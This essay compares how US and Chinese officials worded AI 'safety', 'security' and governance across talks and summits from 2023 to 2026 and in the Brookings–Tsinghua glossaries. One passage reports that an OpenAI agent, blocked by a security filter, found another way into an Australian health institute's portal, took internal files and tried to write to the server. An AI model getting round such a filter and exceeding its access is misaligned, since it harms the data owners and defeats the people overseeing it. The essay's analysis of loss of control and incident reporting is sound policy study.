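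The American and Chinese texts differ in the word that accompanies "risk". The American text uses "safety" three times, each time to describe what the talks were about, and does not use "governance". The Chinese text uses *zhili* (治理), or "governance", four times. *Anquan* is never used there for the subject of the talks and appears only twice, first in Chhabra's job title, as part of "national security", and then in the list of qualities that China wants AI to have.

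English versions of that list of qualities use "safe". The word appears in Geopolitechs and in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), a state broadcaster's report that the Chinese government posted on its English website. Nobody seems to have disputed the translation.

The American list is harder to put into Chinese because it has both "safe" and "secure". A translator who uses *anquan* for "safe" needs another word for "secure". *Kekao* (可靠), "reliable", would fit the rhythm but lose the idea of an attacker. The Chinese foreign ministry avoided the difficulty by leaving the American list out of its readout. Its diplomats had certainly seen the phrase before, because in March 2024 China co-sponsored an American-led United Nations General Assembly resolution with the same three adjectives in its title.

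Washington and Beijing also described the scope of the subject differently. The American text cites the presidents' wish to address the risks of "advanced AI systems", which suggests a focus on the most capable models and on dangers such as misalignment and loss of control. The Chinese text refers to AI technology in general. It also discusses the use of AI for economic and social development, which the White House mentioned as a benefit of safe systems. A discussion of AI in factories would therefore have been on topic under the Chinese description but largely off topic under the American one.

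The governments gave the subject different names, but this does not prove a mistranslation. Proving one would require a sentence spoken in one language and the version the other side heard. The Chinese readout is not presented as a translation of "risk and safety", so it cannot be a mistranslation of that phrase.

The Chinese complaint is a small example of how translation can change a text. The word *daya* (打压) in the phrase about restrictions is harsh, and "suppression" is a fair equivalent. Geopolitechs' translation of the readout used the milder "restrictions and pressure", which the Associated Press also quoted. In a separate analysis, Geopolitechs wrote "restrictions and suppression". English readers who saw only the news report could have thought the Chinese government less angry than it was. The milder wording appeared in a written translation, where translators have time to think,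 and nobody had flagged the word as difficult.

Neither readout defines "risk" or "safety", although the Chinese text confirms that both sides presented their views on the risks. There is no record of whether anyone asked what *anquan* covered or explained whether "safety" included misuse.

### What each side complained about

Watson's statement did not specify how China had misused AI. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted this in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, and recalled China's digital surveillance of its citizens and some American lawmakers' fear of political deepfakes. Geopolitechs guessed that the statement referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The official who had spoken to Han before the meeting instead had in mind the use of AI by China's military and security services. The official's account is the best evidence of what the statement meant,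 because the official knew what the delegation planned to raise.

The Americans brought a national security complaint to a meeting they had described as being about risk and safety. An American could argue that a state's harmful use of AI is one of the risks of AI, but Chinese delegates could argue the same about chip controls, which TC260 later listed among those risks.

The Chinese government did not name its target either, but RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, says the complaint "clearly refers" to the Commerce Department's export controls. RSIS also cites a Reuters report from around the same time that Washington might extend the controls from hardware to AI software. Keaten and Chan mention a second grievance, President Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in China's AI industry.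 The Chinese phrase is general enough to cover both.

The presence of the Commerce Department may have encouraged the Chinese side to press the point, because the department administers the chip export controls that Beijing often criticizes. But the readouts do not identify which part of the department sent people, and Commerce also housed the new US AI Safety Institute. The Americans may have brought Commerce officials to discuss testing models, while the Chinese may have seen them as representatives of the department that was restricting their access to chips.

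Washington's position on discussing the controls was a little unclear. The official told reporters that technology protection was not up for negotiation, and in the next sentence said it was worth opening a channel "on these issues". Han took this to mean that the Americans would discuss the controls without bargaining over them. In Nextgov's fuller quotation, "these issues" could equally mean AI risks. Two journalists on the same call, both working in English, could reasonably have understood the US offer differently.

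### Later accounts of a mismatch

In early commentary, Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but thought the tone positive, since the Americans had described the discussion as candid and constructive and the Chinese had called it professional and in-depth. RSIS thought that both countries had deliberately kept expectations low and that meeting at all was a good sign.

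*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report, gives a harsher account, citing four unnamed attendees. They recalled that the American delegation arrived with high hopes, which the meeting abruptly dashed. The Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and quickly turned to export controls.

This is the closest thing to first-hand testimony about what happened in the room, but it has limits. The newspaper did not identify which delegation the four belonged to, although their interest in American hopes suggests that some or all were American. They also spoke when Washington was considering new talks and people had reasons to explain why the old ones had failed. The "high hopes" do not fit well with the May 2024 briefing, where officials promised no deliverables, although delegates may have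 hoped for more than they told the press.

China's readout partly supports their account. It records the protest about restrictions but contains nothing about runaway AI, either as a danger or as a fantasy. Some people in the Chinese system did take the danger seriously enough for TC260 to list it in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* four months later, even if the delegates in Geneva did not want to discuss it.

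Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials regarded much of the American conversation about misalignment and loss of control as "a bit abstract" and less relevant to the way AI was spreading in China. He also thought they "naturally" saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Chhabra worked for Sullivan, so Sullivan would have received a report of the meeting, but he was describing general attitudes and did not recount any exchange in Geneva. He added that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed in private to believe that the two countries had to cooperate, but that they felt less urgency than the Americans did.

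Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, took part in the talks. He doubts that Chinese officials were as uninterested in very capable AI, or as ignorant of its dangers, as they claimed. He said in 2026 that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that leaders of China's top laboratories complain openly that they lack computing power. He does not think China fell behind on purpose. If Remler is right, "too theoretical" may have been partly a negotiating position, since a government that professes no interest in the most advanced systems can ask why it should accept limits on them. Sullivan thinks the lack of interest was sincere. Neither man suggests that the Chinese officials misunderstood the word "safety".

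Commentators have since offered a simpler explanation, that the two governments sent different kinds of people. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. In his words, "the two sides expected to have different conversations about AI." He also mentions that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its controls in return for Chinese safety measures, was rejected in 2024, but he does not say who proposed it or whether it came up in Geneva.

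MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give much the same account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for Brookings. They say the meeting was a "mismatch" of American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and that this pulled the discussion toward politics and trade. Neither commentary identifies its source for who was in the delegations. Both may rely on the same conversations in Washington, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of two independent accounts.

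The list of institutions does not neatly fit the commentators' description. Of the six Chinese bodies, only the foreign ministry and the Party's foreign affairs office deal mainly with foreign policy. The other four deal with science, planning, the internet and industry. By institution, the Chinese delegation looks more technical than the American one, which came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. But a science ministry can send a diplomat from its international office, and the National Security Council employs experts on AI models. The commentators may be right about the individuals, whose names neither government has published. The clearest support for their view is that Yang, whose department manages relations with Washington, led the Chinese side.

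MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the Geneva meeting focused on military uses of AI. Neither readout mentions the military, but an American official told reporters that delegates would discuss the role of AI in military and national security matters. Bloomberg reported that both sides stressed their wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. Tong Zhao, however, had not expected a substantive discussion of military AI. The subject probably came up, but the public evidence doesn't show that the meeting focused on it.

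Accounts of the mismatch come mostly from Americans, as Chinese delegates have left no comparable recollections. The newsletter Geopolitechs gives some idea of how it may have looked from the Chinese side. Its author had attended several discussions between American and Chinese experts in the months before Geneva. The Americans kept asking whether China took "existential risks" seriously, by which the author meant the use of AI to make or control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most of the Chinese experts were more concerned about their country's right to develop AI and how far American sanctions would go.

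Some of the Chinese experts also thought that their country was already ahead in regulating AI. Chinese companies had to watermark AI-generated content, use lawful training data and submit to safety evaluations, while American rules depended on voluntary promises and on an executive order that might not survive the next election. An American lecture on AI safety could sound odd to these experts, and the different meanings of "safety" may have made it sound odder. A Chinese official who cited mandatory *anquan* evaluations would have meant tests largely for forbidden content, while an American who heard "safety evaluations" might have pictured tests for dangerous capabilities. There is no evidence that this exchange took place in Geneva, though it could have.

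### After the meeting

Both governments said in May 2024 that they wanted to continue. The White House affirmed the need for open lines of communication, and China recommitted to what the presidents had agreed at Woodside. Geopolitechs expected a second round, but RSIS warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. RSIS also recommended that future rounds address human control over nuclear weapons, a subject on which Biden and Xi reached an understanding in Lima that November.

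The second round did not take place under Biden. Sullivan says that during the transition he advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they took a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and did not seem very interested. Their attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the model in both capitals had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

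As new talks approached, the commentators who blamed Geneva's failure on who attended suggested ways to avoid repeating it. MacCarthy and Schonander had heard a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Party's most senior leaders, and feared another political meeting. They advised both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts and to discuss export controls elsewhere. Singer wanted a narrow conversation about how to test models for extreme risks. He thought it had a better chance than in 2024 because Chinese researchers, such as those at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had begun to run such tests themselves.

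MacCarthy and Schonander also proposed starting with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks that AI makes easier; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and reliability failures, such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. An agenda that names specific dangers like these could be translated into Chinese without the word *anquan*.

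## Summit statements from 2023 to 2026 compared

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at five summits between November 2023 and November 2026. After the first two, the White House wrote that the presidents wanted to improve "AI safety". The Chinese government did not use *anquan* for AI in either readout. In 2026 both governments used other terms, such as "incidents", "guardrails" and "human control". The table gives the main phrases, with literal translations of the Chinese.

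| Summit | American wording | Chinese wording | Safety, security or *anquan* in these phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" | 建立人工智能政府间对话 ("establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI") | American: "safety". Chinese: none |
| Lima, November 2024 | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety and international cooperation" | 人工智能治理 ("AI governance"); 人工智能向善普惠 ("AI for good and for the benefit of all") | American: "safety". Chinese: none |
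| Beijing, May 2026 | "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (Bessent) | 人工智能政府间对话 ("intergovernmental dialogue on AI") | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents | 人工智能相关风险和惠益 ("AI-related risks and benefits"); 人工智能事件的沟通渠道 ("communication channel for AI incidents") | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "joint guardrails" (Trump); humans "always be involved" in military decisions (Bessent) | AI "always under human control", probably 始终受控于人 ("always controlled by people") | None, but English reports of Xi's remarks use both "safety" and "security" |

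### "AI safety" at Woodside and Lima

After the Woodside meeting, the White House stated a purpose for the future talks. Biden told reporters afterward that experts from both countries would discuss risk and safety, according to The Washington Times (2023).

The Chinese government announced the same talks without stating a purpose. The Xinhua text by Liu Hua and Tan Jingjing (刘华、谭晶晶) lists the AI dialogue first among joint projects, which also include a working group on narcotics, renewed military contacts and more flights. Xi described AI as an emerging field of common interest, alongside climate change. *Anquan* appears in the phrase "world security" and in the Chinese name of a military consultation mechanism, but never next to AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a longer English version that also summarizes Biden's remarks. In that summary, Biden offers to cooperate on AI,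 and again neither "safety" nor "security" describes it.

In Lima a year later, the White House kept "improve AI safety" but dropped "advanced" before "AI systems", which widened the subject beyond the most capable models. Xinhua's two-sentence report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), mentions only cooperation, AI for good and nuclear weapons. Xinhua may have cut a reference to *anquan* to save space.

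The full Chinese readout, by Xinhua's Han Mo and Yang Yijun (韩墨、杨依军), rules this out. It uses *anquan* nine times, never in reference to AI. The official English version translates eight of these as "security", including in "cybersecurity" and "national security". The ninth is part of *anquan wang* (安全网), translated as "safety nets".

The American and Chinese sentences on AI are otherwise closely parallel. Both mention a candid and constructive dialogue first, then the United Nations resolutions that each country had co-sponsored for the other, and then international cooperation and AI for everyone's good. Officials probably worked from a common draft. But only the White House mentioned AI safety and the risks of AI systems, and only the Chinese government said the dialogue was about *zhili*, or governance.

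The Chinese drafters left out both *anquan* and *fengxian* ("risk"). If they had only wanted to avoid an ambiguous word, they could have dropped *anquan* and kept *fengxian*, which is easy to translate and which their foreign ministry had used after Geneva. A difference over what to emphasize is therefore a more likely explanation than a translation problem, although the drafters may also have wanted a shorter sentence.

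Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints the two governments' English texts together. In the Chinese government's version, the presidents had a "dialogue on AI", with no mention of "governance". Someone comparing the English texts could see that the Chinese side had omitted "safety", but not that it preferred the word "governance".

The White House also wrote that the leaders wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese government left this sentence out of its readout in both languages. However, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a CCTV News (央视新闻) program from China's state broadcaster, credited the Lima meeting with this commitment in nearly the same words. The Chinese side may have agreed to the sentence in 2024 and chosen not to publish it, in which case anyone comparing the readouts that year could have mistaken the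 omission for a disagreement.

### The nuclear sentence

In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House's readout introduces this with the verb "affirmed" and the Chinese government's English version with "stressed", but the commitment is worded identically. The Chinese original is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, literally "should maintain human control of the decision on the use of nuclear weapons".

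Neither "safety" nor "security" appears in any of the three versions, and the commitment is clear without them. The sentence identifies who must be in control (humans), what they must control (a decision) and what the decision is about (the use of nuclear weapons). Each part has an ordinary Chinese equivalent. The Chinese grammar also allows the reading "should uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", but the official English rules it out, and humans are in control under either reading.

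China had not made this statement before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024), and Sullivan called it an important first step. The agreement therefore required Beijing to be willing to make the commitment, as well as clear wording that could be translated.

The sentence is also narrow. It does not mention AI, whose relevance is clear only from the sentence before it. Xinhua's short report made the link explicit by writing "human control, instead of AI". The sentence also does not cover the steps before a decision, such as detecting a missile launch or recommending a target. An official who relies on a false alarm from an AI system still makes the decision, so both governments could keep their word and still cause the accident they fear. According to aisafetychina, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS called a total ban on AI in nuclear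 command and communications unrealistic and proposed more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks.

### Beijing and "non-state actors"

The main Chinese account of the May 2026 summit, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not mention AI. Neither does the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), in which Wang reviewed the results a day later. The White House fact sheet of 17 May dealt mainly with economic ties, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). The clearest descriptions of the planned AI talks came from a television interview and a routine press briefing.

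In his CNBC interview, Bessent said he wanted a "protocol" on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. At the press briefing on 19 May, the Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance, Xinhua reported. Neither man used "safety" or "security" to describe the talks, though commentators soon did. Domino Theory, an online magazine, quotes both men and then describes a debate over whether an "AI safety dialogue" called for tighter or looser controls on chip exports.

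Bessent's phrase is easy to translate because it names the people he was worried about, but it leaves out accidents and misalignment. Accepting his wording would not have committed a Chinese official to discussing a model that escapes its developers' control.

It is also unclear who counts as a "non-state actor." Bessent presumably meant terrorists and criminals, but the term literally includes the companies that build the models and anyone who downloads a published model. A Chinese company could therefore interpret an American proposal to keep models from non-state actors as a proposal to restrict open-source AI.

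During the summit, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also warned that "AI security" should not become "an all-purpose justification", in aisafetychina's translation, for treating civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange as security matters. She supported cooperation against cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud, so her objection was to how broadly the label might be applied.

### The new dialogue and its names

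The September summit in Washington produced a written list of outcomes, whose Chinese wording appears in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026), a report by China's state radio. The two sides agreed to establish a 中美人工智能对话 ("China–US AI dialogue"), exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits, hold the next session in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's English wording matched the Chinese, except that it used "AI-related incidents" instead of "AI incidents". The White House called the channel a "bilateral communication channel", according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

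Since Geneva, American officials had wanted to discuss AI's dangers, and Chinese officials had wanted to discuss economic development. The phrase "risks and benefits" covers both topics but does not specify which risks either side had in mind.

The White House calls the forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, but the Chinese government kept *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, in its list of outcomes. When Trump made the new term official four days after the visit, CCTV News described this as an instruction to the US government. It translated "super intelligence" as *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能) when reporting the order but continued to use *rengong zhineng* for the dialogue.

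This creates a new problem for interpreters, who must choose between two Chinese translations of "SI". The literal one, *chaoji zhineng*, refers to a hypothetical machine far more capable than people, so using it may suggest that the Americans want to talk only about such machines. Using *rengong zhineng* avoids this but hides the American term. Interpreters already faced a similar choice when translating *anquan* into English as either "safety" or "security".

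Journalists and commentators in both countries soon reintroduced the older vocabulary. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and a CBS News report both used "AI safety channel" in their headlines. In Chinese, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from China Economic Net, described the dialogue as a platform for managing *anquan fengxian* (安全风险, "safety or security risks"). Its examples of AI risks were disinformation, leaks of private data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse. They did not include a model out of control, which an American reading "AI safety channel" might have thought of first.

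At a press briefing in Beijing on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that the new arrangement reflected the American approach more than the Chinese one. According to Sputnik's Chinese account, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the reporter contrasted a limited American agenda, focused on AI *anquan* and on warnings between certain parties, with China's broader interest in ethical rules and human control. *Anquan* here referred to the narrower agenda, although Chinese officials often use the word for a very wide one. Guo did not take up the word. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and said China was willing to keep talking to Washington.

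Sources count the sessions differently. The list of outcomes refers to a "next" session in November, presumably because the exchange in New York counted as the first, but CCTV News traced the dialogue back to Geneva and called that the first meeting. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new mechanism would meet for the first time and whether senior officials would attend. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent department", according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (Wallstreetcn, 2026). Neither government appears to have published a readout of a November session by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the session took place.

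### What counts as an incident

The channel may have started before anyone publicly defined its subject. Former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd said in CCTV's October program that he understood the channel was already operating. Caixin (2026) had singled out the channel from the eight points of consensus in its headline, *中美达成八点成果共识*.

"Incident" can refer to a safety or a security problem because it describes an event without giving its cause. The Chinese word in the list of outcomes, *shijian* (事件), also leaves the cause open and is even broader, since it can simply mean "event". CCTV News used the narrower *tufa shijian* (突发事件), a sudden incident or emergency. A problem that engineers discover over several months might be a *shijian* but not a *tufa shijian*.

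Two cases in the CCTV program illustrate what the governments would have to settle. In the first, which CNN had reported, an AI system for analyzing intelligence led US forces to mistake an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. They were preparing to board when an officer rechecked the report and found that its writer had used AI. Lin and colleagues would call this a safety failure because there was no attacker, but it happened inside a military operation. Washington seems very unlikely to report such a mistake to Beijing unless a Chinese ship was involved.

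The second case concerns an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security filter blocked it. The agent found another way into a government health institute's data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. To the institute this was a break-in, and to OpenAI it was unintended behaviour by its system. Both can call it an incident without arguing over the label. However, according to CCTV News, OpenAI did not notice until August and did not inform Australia until 10 September. A channel between governments would have been of little use before then, whatever the two sides called the event.

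Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, set out similar questions for the November session in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. According to the account, the two sides first needed to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behavior amount to serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side that failed to report.

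The account is not an official agenda, and its third suggestion, to give more countries a voice, suits Beijing's position. But the order of its suggestions makes sense, because if the two governments disagree about what counts as a major risk, each could report everything it considers reportable and still leave out what the other most wants to know.

### Guardrails and human control in Shenzhen

Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails" instead, and reports that the two men also discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. Joint guardrails would bind both countries, while minimum guardrails would set a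 low standard, though one agreement could do both.

"Guardrails" already had a political meaning in Chinese diplomacy. In the Chinese readout of the Lima meeting, Xi listed four red lines for the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and its right to development. He called them the most important *fanghulan* (防护栏, "guardrails") and safety nets of the relationship. Engineers usually use "guardrails" for limits on what a model will do, but a Chinese diplomat may take the word to mean limits on how the United States treats China, including through technology controls.

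English-language reports of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen used both "safety" and "security". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) has "safety" in its headline and "AI security risks" in the summary below it, for the same appeal by Xi. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also has "safety". The most likely explanation is that Xi said *anquan* and English writers translated it in two ways. If so, Xi publicly used the word about AI in Shenzhen, after it had been absent from the Woodside and Lima readouts.

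The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi also wanted to keep AI under human control, as he had in Washington in September. Thorbecke quotes a fuller version from China's account of Shenzhen, "always under human control", which closely matches *shizhong shoukong yu ren* (始终受控于人), a phrase that a Chinese scholar used on state radio after the September summit. The phrase translates easily but is far broader than the nuclear sentence from Lima. It applies to all AI and does not specify which decisions people must make, or whether those people are users, companies or the state. Trump, who rejected global regulation at the same summit, could accept the phrase without agreeing to any rule.

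Bessent described a more specific agreement on military AI, which he told CNBC was one of the results of the Shenzhen meeting, according to AsiaOne. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should always be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), so there is no official Chinese text to compare with his words.

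Bessent's wording is weaker than the Lima sentence, which put humans in control of the decision. In his version the machine makes the decision and humans are "involved", which could mean giving the order, approving a recommendation or watching a screen. He also did not explain which military actions are "major". Headlines made the agreement sound firmer. Faisal's had humans "in control", and Udinmwen's (2026) was *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Udinmwen also notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

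## The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries

Neither government explained what it meant for humans to be "involved" in military decisions, as Bessent put it after the Shenzhen summit. By then, experts in the Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua CISS had been defining such terms for several years. From August 2024 to January 2026, the two teams defined 36 terms, including "meaningful human control" and "loss of control". Each team wrote its own definitions and published them as a separate glossary. The American glossary has no entry for "safety" or "security", and the Chinese one appears to have none either.

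### Why the teams wanted a glossary

The dialogue grew out of an AI session at a forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. In the Brookings webinar transcript *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian recalls that Brookings then approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister about holding talks. The first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, worried that two governments building up military AI without talking might misread each other and end up in a conflict neither wanted.

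For the first few years, the teams published nothing. Meserole thinks privacy helped build trust, as did dinners and side conversations. Some caution remained. CISS's interim report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), names 17 Chinese team members and adds that a few others preferred not to be identified.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos explaining how it understood various topics. Meserole found the memos on AI's "failure modes", or the ways it can go wrong, among the most useful. If each country believes the other does not understand these dangers and will rush ahead, each has a reason to neglect its own safeguards. The memos gave both teams evidence that their counterparts understood the dangers.

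The teams also worked through scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, started with simple hypothetical cases and moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same side. She wrote them so that either country could have caused the accident. Sometimes the Chinese team supplied the scenarios, and differences between the two sides' choices showed what each considered most dangerous.

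Memos and scenarios describe events, so they can work without an agreed label for the danger. A player responding to a drone that fires by mistake doesn't need to know whether this is a safety or a security problem. But the teams also wanted to discuss rules, which require agreed terms. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said the lack of shared definitions had been "a limiting factor" early on. Dong Ting of Tsinghua CISS, who joined the terminology work in 2023, recalled that everyone agreed the risks of AI needed managing, but it was unclear even what those risks were, and some turned out to be familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse.

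### From a joint glossary to parallel lists

The teams formed a working group on terminology and exchanged lists of terms. By February 2023, according to CISS, the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two teams had reached "joint interpretation" of 25 terms. This phrase probably overstates what they had settled, because when the group met by video that September, CISS (2023) described 25 "overlapping entries", and the experts agreed to keep discussing how to interpret them.

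At that meeting, the plan was still to release a joint glossary. In Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed a first batch of six terms. Five, including "lethality", concerned weapons and autonomy, and the sixth was human–machine interaction. By then they had changed their method. Brookings reported that the experts compared definitions their governments' agencies had already published, rather than looking for a shared definition of each term.

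The first lists appeared on 30 August 2024. Brookings (2024) published the American definitions on a web page that it calls "a living document". The Chinese team published its definitions in Chinese and in an English version, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Each list has 26 main entries in the same five groups, which range from weapons to the relationship between humans and machines.

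The twelfth round, held in Munich in February 2025, produced more terms. The two sides proposed 20 AI-risk terms and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added its nine on 15 March, and CISS announced Part I a week later. Brookings' nine are catastrophic risk, existential risk, controllability, governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, an out-of-control military crisis, strategic stability and dual-use technology. On 20 January 2026 Brookings added one more term, which must be "loss of control". The Chinese definition is in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which is dated December but appeared on the center's website the same day as the American one.

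Brookings explains that the parallel form is meant to help each team understand precisely what the other intends. It does not explain what became of the joint glossary. The American team relied heavily on Defense Department dictionaries and directives, and the Chinese team on a People's Liberation Army dictionary, national standards and government position papers. Scholars can quote these official definitions but have no authority to merge them, which may be part of the reason the glossaries remained separate.

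In January 2025 Xiao still hoped for consensus on a joint glossary, and cited the one that five nuclear powers had produced for nuclear terms. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu 2025), a China Daily report on the same webinar, called the existing lists a "shared glossary", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the two sides had agreed on the definitions. The Chinese edition of a later CISS report states more clearly that the two sides issued their terminology reports *gezi* (各自), "each separately".

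Some of the paired definitions are nevertheless almost identical. Both teams define an unmanned system as an electro-mechanical system, with no human operator aboard, that can exert its power to carry out missions. The Americans took this definition from a US standards agency, and the Chinese wording is so close that it probably has the same origin. The only notable difference is that the American definition excludes missiles.

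Other headings came from English and suited Chinese poorly. For "chain of command", the Chinese team offered "command relationship" as the nearest equivalent. An American "decision point" is a place and time where a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese team matched it with *dingxia juexin* (定下决心), literally "making up one's mind", which refers to the decision itself. In the entries, the team noted these mismatches, which a fluent translation would have hidden from American readers.

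### No entry for "safety" or "security"

The two institutions use different names for their dialogue. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings publication, calls it a dialogue on AI and "national security", while CISS uses "international security". In Chinese the two phrases look and sound alike, *guojia anquan* (国家安全) and *guoji anquan* (国际安全), but the first includes the security of China's political system. The Chinese hosts may have preferred a name that did not seem to open this subject to foreign discussion. They are not strict about it, however, and Xiao said "AI and national security" when speaking English at the webinar.

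None of the 36 American entries defines "safety" or "security". *Anquan* is not among the 26 Chinese entries of 2024, and Part II covers only one term, loss of control. Part I covers nine terms that both sides defined. Neither "safety" nor "security" is among Brookings' nine, so *anquan* is very unlikely to be among the Chinese nine. Neither institution has given a reason for the omission.

One likely reason is that the project began with weapons, where the urgent questions were what counts as autonomous and who gives the order to fire. The participants may also have felt little need for an entry because they knew the distinction in English. At the webinar, Xiao spoke of "safety and security risks". Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert on cybersecurity, said that talks on cyberspace had broken down into accusations because nobody could verify how states behaved. He thought AI safety was a more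 promising subject because it was more technical and nobody wanted AI out of control. Lu used "safety" much as Lin and colleagues do.

A third possibility is that someone proposed the words, but the teams could not agree to define them or ran out of time. The teams exchanged many more terms than they defined, and have not published the full lists.

The Chinese glossary is harder to read in English because the team used *anquan* repeatedly without defining it. The table compares the Chinese original of the 2024 glossary with CISS's own English version.

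| Where it appears | Chinese | CISS's English |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons systems | 安全、可信、可靠、可控地使用 | "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably used" |
| Autonomous weapons | 安全、可靠、可控 | "secure, reliable, manageable" |
| AI life cycle | 安全与隐私 | "security and privacy" |
| Trustworthy AI | 社会安全 | "social security" |
| Controllability | 伦理、法律和安全标准 | "ethical, legal and safety standards" |
| Authorization of an operation | 安全且有效地完成 | "accomplished safely and effectively" |

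The first two phrases come from the same Chinese government paper on autonomous weapons and describe the same quality, but one has "safely" and the other "secure". CISS probably translated the first phrase itself and copied the second, since its footnotes cite the paper's Chinese text for the first and an English text for the second. An American comparing the two entries might look for a distinction that the Chinese government never made.

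The American glossary has a smaller gap of the same kind. Its entry on reliability repeats a Defense Department principle that the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of AI must be tested. A Chinese reader can see that the department distinguishes safety from security, but not how they differ.

### Two definitions of loss of control

Brookings defines loss of control as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The American team lists misalignment and a system's capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes. The term "AI safety", in its older sense, referred to these dangers.

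The Chinese entry, which is several pages long, is by Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at the China University of Political Science and Law. Li found no established definition in Chinese writing of *shikong* (失控), loss of control, as applied to AI, so he started from the ordinary meaning of "control" and treated *shikong* as its opposite. Under his definition, control is lost when an AI system does not operate according to the objectives that humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene in it.

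The word "or" makes Li's definition much wider than the American one. A system that pursues the wrong objective meets Li's first condition even if its operator can switch it off at any moment. The American team treats misalignment as a possible cause of losing control, which happens only when people can no longer direct or oversee the system.

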